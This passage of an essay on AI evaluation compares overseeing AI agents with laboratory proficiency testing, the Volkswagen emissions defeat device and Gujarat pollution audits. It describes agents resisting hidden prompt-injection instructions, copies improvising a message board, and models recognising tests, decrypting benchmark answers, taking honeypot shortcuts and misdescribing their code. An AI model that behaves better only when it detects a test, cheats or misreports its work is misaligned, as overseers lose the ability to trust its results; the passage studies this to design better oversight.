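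### Disguised tasks for an AI

Giving an AI a disguised task takes almost no effort, because a program can put it in the same queue as the real work. Most of the effort goes into making the task convincing. If engineers at the water plant invent a low-chlorine alarm, the reading has to fit the pump speeds, the flow and the maintenance calendar, all of which the AI may be able to see. The engineers also have to keep the AI from responding to the invented reading by adding too much chlorine to real water.

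An overseer could measure how much disguise matters. Suppose the engineers prepare 200 alarms with known causes and choose 100 at random to label as tests. The AI explains 98 of the labelled alarms correctly, but only 85 of the disguised ones. The gap is 13 percentage points, and its standard uncertainty is:

√(0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.038

Doubling this gives a range of roughly 5 to 21 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers chose at random which alarms to label, so the gap can't come from one group being harder, as it could in the drug-testing figures.

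A gap of zero would be harder to interpret, because the AI may have recognised the disguised alarms as tests too. The engineers would still need the comparison with real alarms.

### When the laboratories are copies of one model

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a town might have some of them operate its plant and others check the work. The nearest existing rule for this situation is CLIA's ban on discussion between sites of one laboratory. People follow that rule largely because they could lose a certificate, but a similar threat probably would not work on copies of a model. The agents in OpenAI's test were also supposed to work alone, and they improvised a message board.

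The overseer would therefore have to enforce the ban by separating the copies. They could not share a memory, file store, code repository or any other service where one copy can leave text for another. The separation would also have to continue between rounds. A laboratory may talk freely once the deadline has passed, because the next round uses new samples. But if copies keep notes from one round to the next, or the developer trains the next version on transcripts of the last round, later copies may learn what the disguised tasks look like.

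The overseer could also test whether copies of the AI system consult each other. At the water plant, the health officer could give each of two copies a bottle, with identical labels but different chlorine levels, say 0.20 and 0.35 mg/L. If each copy has to run the analyser itself and one reports the value of the other's bottle, the separation between them has probably failed. This would catch copied answers, but not general advice on how to recognise a test.

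Even perfectly separated copies would share most of their errors, because they have the same training, instructions and evidence. The Memphis judge objected to one supervisor testing for two laboratories, and two copies of a model are more like that one supervisor than two laboratories. If 50 copies each explain the same 100 alarms and all get the same eight wrong, their 5,000 answers contain no more information about the model's accuracy than one copy's 100. The assigned value has to come from outside the model, for example from the engineers who disconnected the sensor.

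Because AI copies are similar, the overseer can test a few and apply the results to all the others, provided that they run the same version with the same instructions and tools. Human laboratories each need their own samples, because a good score at one doesn't show that another is accurate. With AI copies, the overseer can spend the money on a larger number of well-disguised tasks instead of on testing every copy.

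The same similarity makes failure more serious. When CMS revokes one laboratory's certificate, doctors can send their samples to another. If a model fails, every copy has failed, so a town that uses it both to run the plant and to check the water would need people, or a different system, ready to take over both jobs. Test cases also need better disguise. A clumsily staged one might fool 40 laboratories out of 50, but if one copy of a model can recognise it, the rest probably can too.

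## Government AI institutes testing the same agents together

The organisations that test AI systems have no regular proficiency scheme of their own. The closest equivalent is a series of three joint exercises by a network of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

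### Three institutes and one model

In November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public question sets. For one set, the school maths problems in GSM8K, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported first results of 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. After sharing their code and reading one another's transcripts, the institutes traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%.

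The standard deviation between the institutes was 3.4 percentage points before the correction and 0.9 after it. The UK and the US gave their uncertainties as only 0.6 and 0.5 points, which presumably covered chance variation but not mistakes in the set-up. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US, which had put the most work into its prompt, at 82.7.

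Each institute measured the same thing with its own equipment, so this small pilot was closer to a proficiency test than the larger exercises that followed. In a real proficiency test, though, Singapore's 89.9% would have stood as its score for the round. The institutes wanted to find out together why their results differed, which is probably more useful in a young field than grading each institute. But they agreed only after comparing results, so their agreement is weak evidence that each would measure the next model correctly on its own.

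The second exercise, which UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) dates to February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two open models on prompts that invited harmful answers. An AI judge and human annotators both graded the responses. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement arose when a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

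### Two agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Every member of the network except the US took part. The network published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

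The main part concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks with simulated tools in English and translated them into eight other languages. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In another 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining 25 were harmless requests that needed care, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

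Singapore ran each of two agents once on every task in every language. The larger one, a closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one, an open model, passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%.

These figures reflect both safety and skill. An agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless request, or could not work the tools. It could also pass because it lacked skill. Canada's annotators suspected that the agents resisted some hidden instructions in Farsi only because they were bad at following Farsi instructions, and they expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

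### A judge that was right on average

Two AI judges and human annotators graded the transcripts. The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although in Mandarin both were stricter. Some disagreements arose because the judges were wrong about whether the task was harmful. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The organisers already knew which tasks were harmful, so France wrote an alternative prompt that gave the judges this information.

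The Japanese institute compared one judge's grades with people's for each kind of task. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, its figures for the larger agent in English are:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 17 | 17 |
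| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge disagreed with people on at least 30 tasks, yet its overall pass rate was identical to theirs. An overseer who used a sample of human grades to correct only the judge's average would have found nothing to correct. The overseer has to correct each kind of task separately, which requires a larger sample of human grades.

### Did the people agree with each other?

The human grades served as the assigned value for the judges, so the reliability of those grades matters. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English transcripts. The Australian and Japanese figures for English differ by at most one task in every group but one. The exception is the smaller agent's results on the 25 harmless requests that needed care, where Australia reports three passes (12%) and Japan seven (28%). The close agreement elsewhere is reassuring, but less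 so because both institutes started from Singapore's grades.

Comparisons between languages are harder to trust, because a single institute usually graded all the transcripts in a language. On the 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, the larger agent passed one in Mandarin, three in Japanese, four in English and all 13 in Swahili. The agent may have behaved differently in Swahili, or the Kenyan annotators may have applied the criteria differently, and the design cannot separate these explanations. If the institutes had translated a few dozen transcripts and graded one another's, they could have estimated how much of the difference came from the graders.

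The annotators were partly blinded. After the second exercise, participants had asked the organisers to keep the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so that annotators would not copy them.

### How much the settings mattered

In a separate part on cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking puzzles. Scoring needs no judge because it only checks whether the agent submitted the right flag. The institutes gave the agents ten attempts at each puzzle and then changed one setting at a time.

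| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 | E's Intercode score fell by about two fifths; F's hardly changed |
| Two more elaborate prompts | E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62%, and F's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Removing one of the main tools | Small losses; the agents found workarounds |
| Doubling the limit on output to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |

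In a statistical model of all the runs, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. (The list of key findings attributes this effect to Model F, apparently by mistake, but the detailed results show it for E.) Luck also affected the results. For 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. In the fraud tests, each agent had only one attempt at each task.

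Software faults may have mattered more than any of these settings. One puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of E's failures on Intercode and 40% of F's.

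Leaving those attempts out would raise E's score from about 68% to 70% and F's from about 57% to 68%, shrinking the gap from 11 points to roughly 2. This probably overcorrects, because the search does not show that a fault caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues point out that a more capable model could have solved these puzzles another way. Still, much of the gap may come from how the two models handled a broken test.

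### What a proficiency test would have added

| | Medical proficiency test | Third joint exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | The organiser sets it and withholds it until the deadline | Human grades for fraud and leaks; correct flags for hacking |
| Blind items | Laboratories usually know that a sample is a test, but not its value | Mostly public tasks; some agents remarked that they were in a simulation |
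| Repeats at each site | Every laboratory measures every sample | Singapore alone ran the main fraud and leak tests; three institutes divided up the hacking settings |
| Score for each participant | Yes, with penalties for repeated failure | None |
| Consultation | Forbidden before the deadline | Part of the plan |

The most serious gap is the lack of results from each site. More runs at one institute cannot reveal an error in its set-up, just as more analysers could not reveal a faulty bottle of calibration solution. To estimate how much results differ between institutes, several institutes have to run the same test separately and each publish its results. In the 2024 pilot, the standard deviation between institutes was several points before they debugged their code. The figure for the agents in the third exercise is unknown. It could well be larger, because agents depend on more software.

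Without individual scores, an institute that grades too leniently cannot find out. The human grades also had no outside check, so the disagreement rates of 15% to 41% include both the judges' mistakes and the annotators'. The hacking puzzles avoid this problem because an agent proves success by finding a flag, but few of the things an overseer wants to know about an agent can be checked that way.

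### When models make the same mistake

The third exercise used two different models as judges. In Farsi, one disagreed with people on 22% of tasks and the other on 27%. Both would be wrong on about 6% of tasks if their errors were unrelated, and on 22% if their errors overlapped completely. Because the only grades are pass and fail, the judges give the same grade whenever both are wrong.

Two studies from 2025 measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions, where they can be wrong in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the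 figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more, as expected, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both models and people. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both answer correctly are marked as making the same error. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend.

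Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. If both are right 90% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 81%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46. A value of 0 means that they are no more alike than chance would make them. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.)

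Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral one. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they replaced the answer key with a judge's own answers. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it shared some of their mistakes, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

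Shared errors remove most of the benefit of a panel. Kohli's nine judges would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote if their errors had been independent. They reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. By the same calculation, human annotators on those questions were worth 5.8, so people also share errors, but far fewer.

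More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

A panel can still be worth having because it usually beats the average judge, as Kohli acknowledges, and an overseer without an answer key may not know which judge is best. But its votes should not be treated as independent observations. For the ten small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, treating them that way would make the margin of error about 40% too narrow. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when judges disagree at least one must be wrong, and a person can look at that case. People also need to check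 a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the judges share.

### The guidance of 2026

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, the institutes' first joint guidance. It is non-binding and meant for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators compare an AI judge's grades with people's on a representative sample, and do the same for any model that scans transcripts for cheating. It also recommends keeping complete logs of both the tested model and the judge. Evaluators are advised to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because a prompt tuned on the final questions will make the model look better than it is.

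The guidance sets no minimum size for the human sample and no minimum level of agreement for using a judge. An evaluator could compare 20 grades, find 70% agreement and still claim to have followed it. The guidance also suggests using several judges and calculating how well they agree, but does not mention that they may share errors. It also suggests correcting the judge with a sample of human grades, which is safer.

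The network's guidance doesn't cover agents, tests of a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. It therefore leaves out most of what the third exercise examined, including the transcripts on which judges and people often disagreed. For agents, the network refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, the US guidance on automated benchmark tests. CAISI (2026), the US member of the network, had released a draft of its benchmark guidance for public comment by February. The network's guidance takes three design principles from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further joint guidance, particularly on agents.

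### Should AI evaluators need accreditation?

Outside assessors could accredit AI evaluators as they accredit laboratories, and expect them to take part in proficiency tests. The 2024 pilot is a good argument for this, because three well-funded government institutes got different results when testing on school maths problems until they read each other's code. A company that buys a single evaluation has no other result to compare it with.

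Evaluators have good reasons to keep test questions private, which is another argument for using an assessor bound by confidentiality. Canada's institute, in an essay that UK AISI summarises, favours openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material and anything that could leak into training data. The assessor could check the parts of a test that readers can't see.

Accreditation might also help more evaluators become credible. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR programme. Few other measurements could reveal a bias in that programme. These numbers exaggerate the concentration because Costa chose many of the models to study METR's results, but overlapping measurements are still lacking.

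The case against accreditation is that assessors would have few standards to judge evaluators by. Medical laboratories had reference methods for measuring cholesterol before regulators could enforce limits on error, but AI evaluators have no agreed definition of a safe agent, and a method may be out of date before an assessor has approved it. Accreditation could therefore certify good record-keeping rather than good testing. It would also cost money, which favours large firms, and it would not settle who should pay the evaluator.

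These objections are strong against a general licence to evaluate AI, but weaker against accreditation for one narrow task at a time, which is how medical laboratories are already accredited. A proficiency test could come first. Suppose an organiser simulates the town's water plant and produces 200 transcripts, in 40 of which the AI has changed the chlorine analyser's offset. Every evaluator receives the same 200 transcripts and has to identify the ones where the AI made this change. An evaluator that correctly flags 34 of the 40 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 160 has a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

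The organiser knows the right answers from running the simulation. The margin of error on the detection rate would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the scheme would need several rounds to separate good evaluators from average ones. The scheme would also need transcripts that resemble those of real agents, because an evaluator who can spot a staged change to the offset may still miss one that an AI has tried to hide.

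## Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

From the 2009 to the 2015 model year, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test and then polluted heavily on the road. The California Air Resources Board gives this figure in its announcement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The laboratory's analysers were accurate, and nobody had interfered with them. The exhaust was clean during the test because software in the engine recognised the test and switched the emission controls fully on.

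The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### How the software recognised the test

In the US test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a speed profile. The main city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is public and never changes, any laboratory can run the same test, and anyone can calculate in advance how far the car will have gone at each second.

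Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from engine software and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The software begins by assuming that a test is under way. Once the car first exceeds a set speed, it tracks the time t and the distance d. It stores several pairs of curves that follow known test cycles, and the car still matches a pair as long as

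d_lower(t) ≤ d ≤ d_upper(t)

If the distance falls outside a band, the software rules that band out for the rest of the trip. A driver who turns onto a motorway, for example, soon travels farther than the city cycle's band allows. Once the software has ruled out every band, the engine switches to its normal settings, which clean the exhaust less.

The earliest version that Contag and colleagues list had no bands. Later versions had seven, and from 2009 some had ten. Some of the added bands were loose (one fitted ten different official cycles). For these, the software also checked the steering wheel, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. It ruled the band out if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second.

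Software designed to cheat an emissions test is safer if it treats all driving as a test by default, because a false alarm only makes the car run clean for a while, whereas a missed test may make it fail. A crude signal can therefore be enough. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which prevented stalling but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. Testers always had the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

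To keep emissions low all the time, some of the Volkswagens would have had to burn extra fuel at least every five minutes to clear the NOx stored in a catalyst. Others would have used more of an injected urea solution that someone has to refill.

### Three cars on ordinary roads

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to find out how European diesels sold in the US performed in real driving. It paid about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre.

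For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars around California with a portable analyser connected to the exhaust. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two were Volkswagens, and Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) named them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat. The third was a heavier car from another manufacturer. The US limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

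| Route | Jetta (g/km) | Passat (g/km) | Third car (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.61 (14 × limit) | 0.34 (8 ×) | 0.05 (1.1 ×) |
| Los Angeles | 0.99 (23 ×) | 0.81 (19 ×) | 0.07 (1.6 ×) |
| Hills | 1.51 (35 ×) | 0.67 (16 ×) | 0.41 (10 ×) |
| San Diego | 1.48 (34 ×) | 0.68 (16 ×) | Not driven |
| San Francisco | Not driven | 0.82 (19 ×) | 0.05 (1.2 ×) |

Thompson and colleagues reported that emissions ranged from 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and from 5 to 20 times for the Passat. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on.

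The third car's result in the hills shows that a high reading on one hard route does not prove cheating. The Volkswagens, by contrast, were far over the limit on every route.

### Why the official laboratory disagreed

CARB then tested both Volkswagens in the laboratory it uses to certify cars. The Jetta emitted 0.022 g/km, about half the limit, and the Passat emitted 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit. The Jetta had therefore emitted 28 to 68 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The true discrepancy was probably larger, because the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, and the road trips began with a warm engine.

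The portable analyser might have been wrong, so Thompson and colleagues tested it on the Passat on the rollers. It read 0.015 g/km where the laboratory's own instruments read 0.018, so it could not have overstated the road emissions many times over. The cars' diagnostic systems also showed no faults. The cars therefore did behave differently on the road, and the researchers suggested engineering reasons, such as a catalyst that was too small or a setting that saved urea. They took the low laboratory emissions as further confirmation that the cars were "operating as intended". The manufacturer had in fact intended the cars to recognise the test and emit less during it.

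The exhaust data did not show why the cars behaved differently. The reason mattered because US law bans defeat devices, software that weakens emission controls in normal driving, but allows exceptions, for instance to protect the engine. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, until regulators demanded an explanation that fitted the data. According to a letter from CARB (2015), Volkswagen admitted on September 3, 2015, that it had used a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

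Contag and colleagues later confirmed this independently of the company. They searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years. They also found one in the Fiat 500X that used a timer.

### Testing on the road

On September 25, 2015, the EPA began retesting all 2015 and 2016 diesel cars on the US market with procedures designed to expose defeat devices. Within six weeks, these tests led to new allegations about larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche engines, according to an official announcement carried by ScienceBlog. Changing the test exposes defeat devices because the new test no longer matches the stored curves they use to recognise it.

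Europe had reason to act before the scandal. ICCT (2014) had analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, and an EU working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new models. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers had not hidden the software responsible, and claimed that legal exemptions covered it.

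Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads with a portable analyser. The road limit is the laboratory limit, 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars, multiplied by a tolerance factor. This factor was at first 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre, and fell to 1.43 in 2020 and later to 1.1. Part of the tolerance covers the portable analyser's error, but the two instruments differed by less than 20% in the Passat comparison. Most of the original 110% margin gave manufacturers time to improve their cars.

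The road test also has weaknesses. A trip counts only if temperature, altitude and driving style stay within set ranges, so software could still relax the emissions controls outside them. A car could in principle also detect the analyser mounted at its rear, for example with its parking sensors.

Roadside remote sensing avoids both problems. An instrument beside the road shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car, while a camera records the number plate so that analysts can look up the model. The car carries no equipment and has no cue to react to. A single reading takes less than a second and is very noisy, but averaging 400 readings for one model cuts the noise to a twentieth. ICCT (2020) lists undiscovered defeat devices among the things such real-world data could reveal. The method can show that a model has high emissions, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

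Before the reforms, diesel cars that had passed the laboratory test emitted on average 2.3 times the limit in real driving, according to a 2017 study described by ICCT. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found that diesel cars approved under the road test emit much less NOx than those approved shortly before it. These measurements are better evidence of improvement than the road test results, because manufacturers design cars to pass that test. The older cars can stay in use for many years.

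### One added line about testing

Some AI models recognise tests too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs of the BrowseComp web-research test in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and cheated by decrypting the answers. In a more recent model, recognising a test seems to have prevented some cheating.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with a honeypot, a staged task that contains a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

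peralice calls these results very tentative, since the research took only a couple of days. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only one environment and chose the added line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so other wordings might have less effect. In response to a reader's comment, peralice also dropped the original title, which called the model very paranoid.

The line about measuring behaviour may instead have reduced cheating by acting as a mild instruction not to cheat, since it implies that someone cares how the model behaves. In the Cybench audit, a plain rule against looking up solutions more than halved cheating. A useful control would be a line stating that the task is real work and that a person will review how the model did it. If that reduced cheating just as much, Fable 5.2 would be reacting to scrutiny in general, not specifically to tests.

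The post also reports that on a benchmark of such honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first, peralice took some of the flagged runs for grading errors because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from those the model had described. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak scoring rule in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. In peralice's judgement, it lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

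Anthropic examined the internal activity of the related model Mythos 5.2 during behavioural tests for signs that it recognised them, much as Contag and colleagues examined the engine software. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of transcripts, an AI judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the good results in these tests make the model look better than it is.

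### Real improvement or recognition?

A report from December 2026 seems to show that the newest models cheat much less. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran leading models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

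The gap between 1% and 63% is too large to be chance, but the order among the best models is less certain. If each scenario had one variant, there were 125 runs per model, so 0.8% is a single run. The two Anthropic models also tied here, but peralice found a threefold difference between them, so the size of any improvement depends on the test.

A low cheating rate may mean that the models have stopped taking shortcuts in general, or that they have become better at detecting shortcuts planted as bait. Adding a label to randomly chosen tasks, as with blind samples, can reveal whether they are detecting the tests, but only if they don't already recognise the unlabelled tasks as tests. Another check is to make the tasks gradually more realistic. If cheating rises as the artificial details disappear, the rate was low because the models recognised the tests.

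The most convincing comparison is between staged tasks and real work. The West Virginia study is a good model because it used the same portable analyser in the laboratory and on the road, and checked it against the laboratory's instruments. An overseer would likewise apply one checking method to staged and real tasks, after trying it on tasks with known answers. The overseer would also have to count cheating per opportunity rather than per task, because a honeypot always offers a shortcut, while most real jobs may not. Otherwise, a lower rate in real work could simply reflect fewer opportunities to cheat.

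### What "on the road" means for an AI

The equivalent of a road test for an AI is to check a random sample of its real work after it has finished. At the water plant, a system that the AI cannot write to would store a record of every job, including the AI's commands and results. A week later, a computer that the AI cannot access would pick 100 jobs at random, and engineers would check them with their own instruments. As with the dismissed alarms, the sample is drawn afterwards so that the AI cannot know which jobs will be checked and take more care over those.

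The AI may still know that someone checks some of its work and behave better throughout, which would be good for the town. Volkswagen's software kept emissions low until it could rule out a test. An AI that did the same could never rule out a check, so it would keep behaving well.

Engineers can reread a maintenance plan or rerun code a week later, but by then the water is gone, and chlorine fades in a stored sample. To know what was in the water, the health officer needs an instrument that records at the time, such as a logger at a kitchen tap.

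Sampling also works poorly against rare misconduct. By checking a sample of 100 jobs, the engineers have an 87% chance of catching an AI that cheats in 2% of its jobs, but less than a 10% chance if it cheats in one job in a thousand. They would need to check about 3,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of catching the rarer cheating.

Privacy is a bigger problem than in staged tests, because real jobs contain real people's information. A customer who writes to the plant about discoloured water may mention an illness. Removing names before the engineers read the records would help, but it could also remove evidence, such as evidence that the AI sent a warning to the wrong household. If customers can opt out and the AI can see who has done so, it can identify the work that nobody will check.

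The other drawback is delay. The first affected Volkswagens were 2009 models, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. At the water plant, a sample drawn a week later could reveal a false chlorine report only after people had drunk the water. So the town would still have to test a new model before connecting it to the pumps, even though the model might recognise that test.

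## Who pays the pollution auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The laboratory that tested Volkswagen's diesels measured them accurately, but Volkswagen had programmed the cars to emit less during tests. Sometimes the people measuring are at fault, especially if their income depends on a pleasing result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

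### An audit that cost less than its measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

Under the rules, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports. But a plant could still look for an auditor who would report what it wanted.

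Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that many auditors didn't take all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

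1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and with the same methods. Auditors knew the odds, but these visits, called back-checks, were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

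To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a difference for each pollutant:

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged these differences over the pollutants and ranked the auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, and the typical back-check came ten days after the audit, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting. But an auditor whose readings are too low on average is probably understating them deliberately.

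### How far the reports were from the truth

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

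The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. If the bunching had come from plants spending just enough on filters to comply, it should have appeared in both. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
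| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, back-checks | 56% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, the excess of compliant readings in the auditors' reports fell by 81%, from about 29 percentage points to 5.

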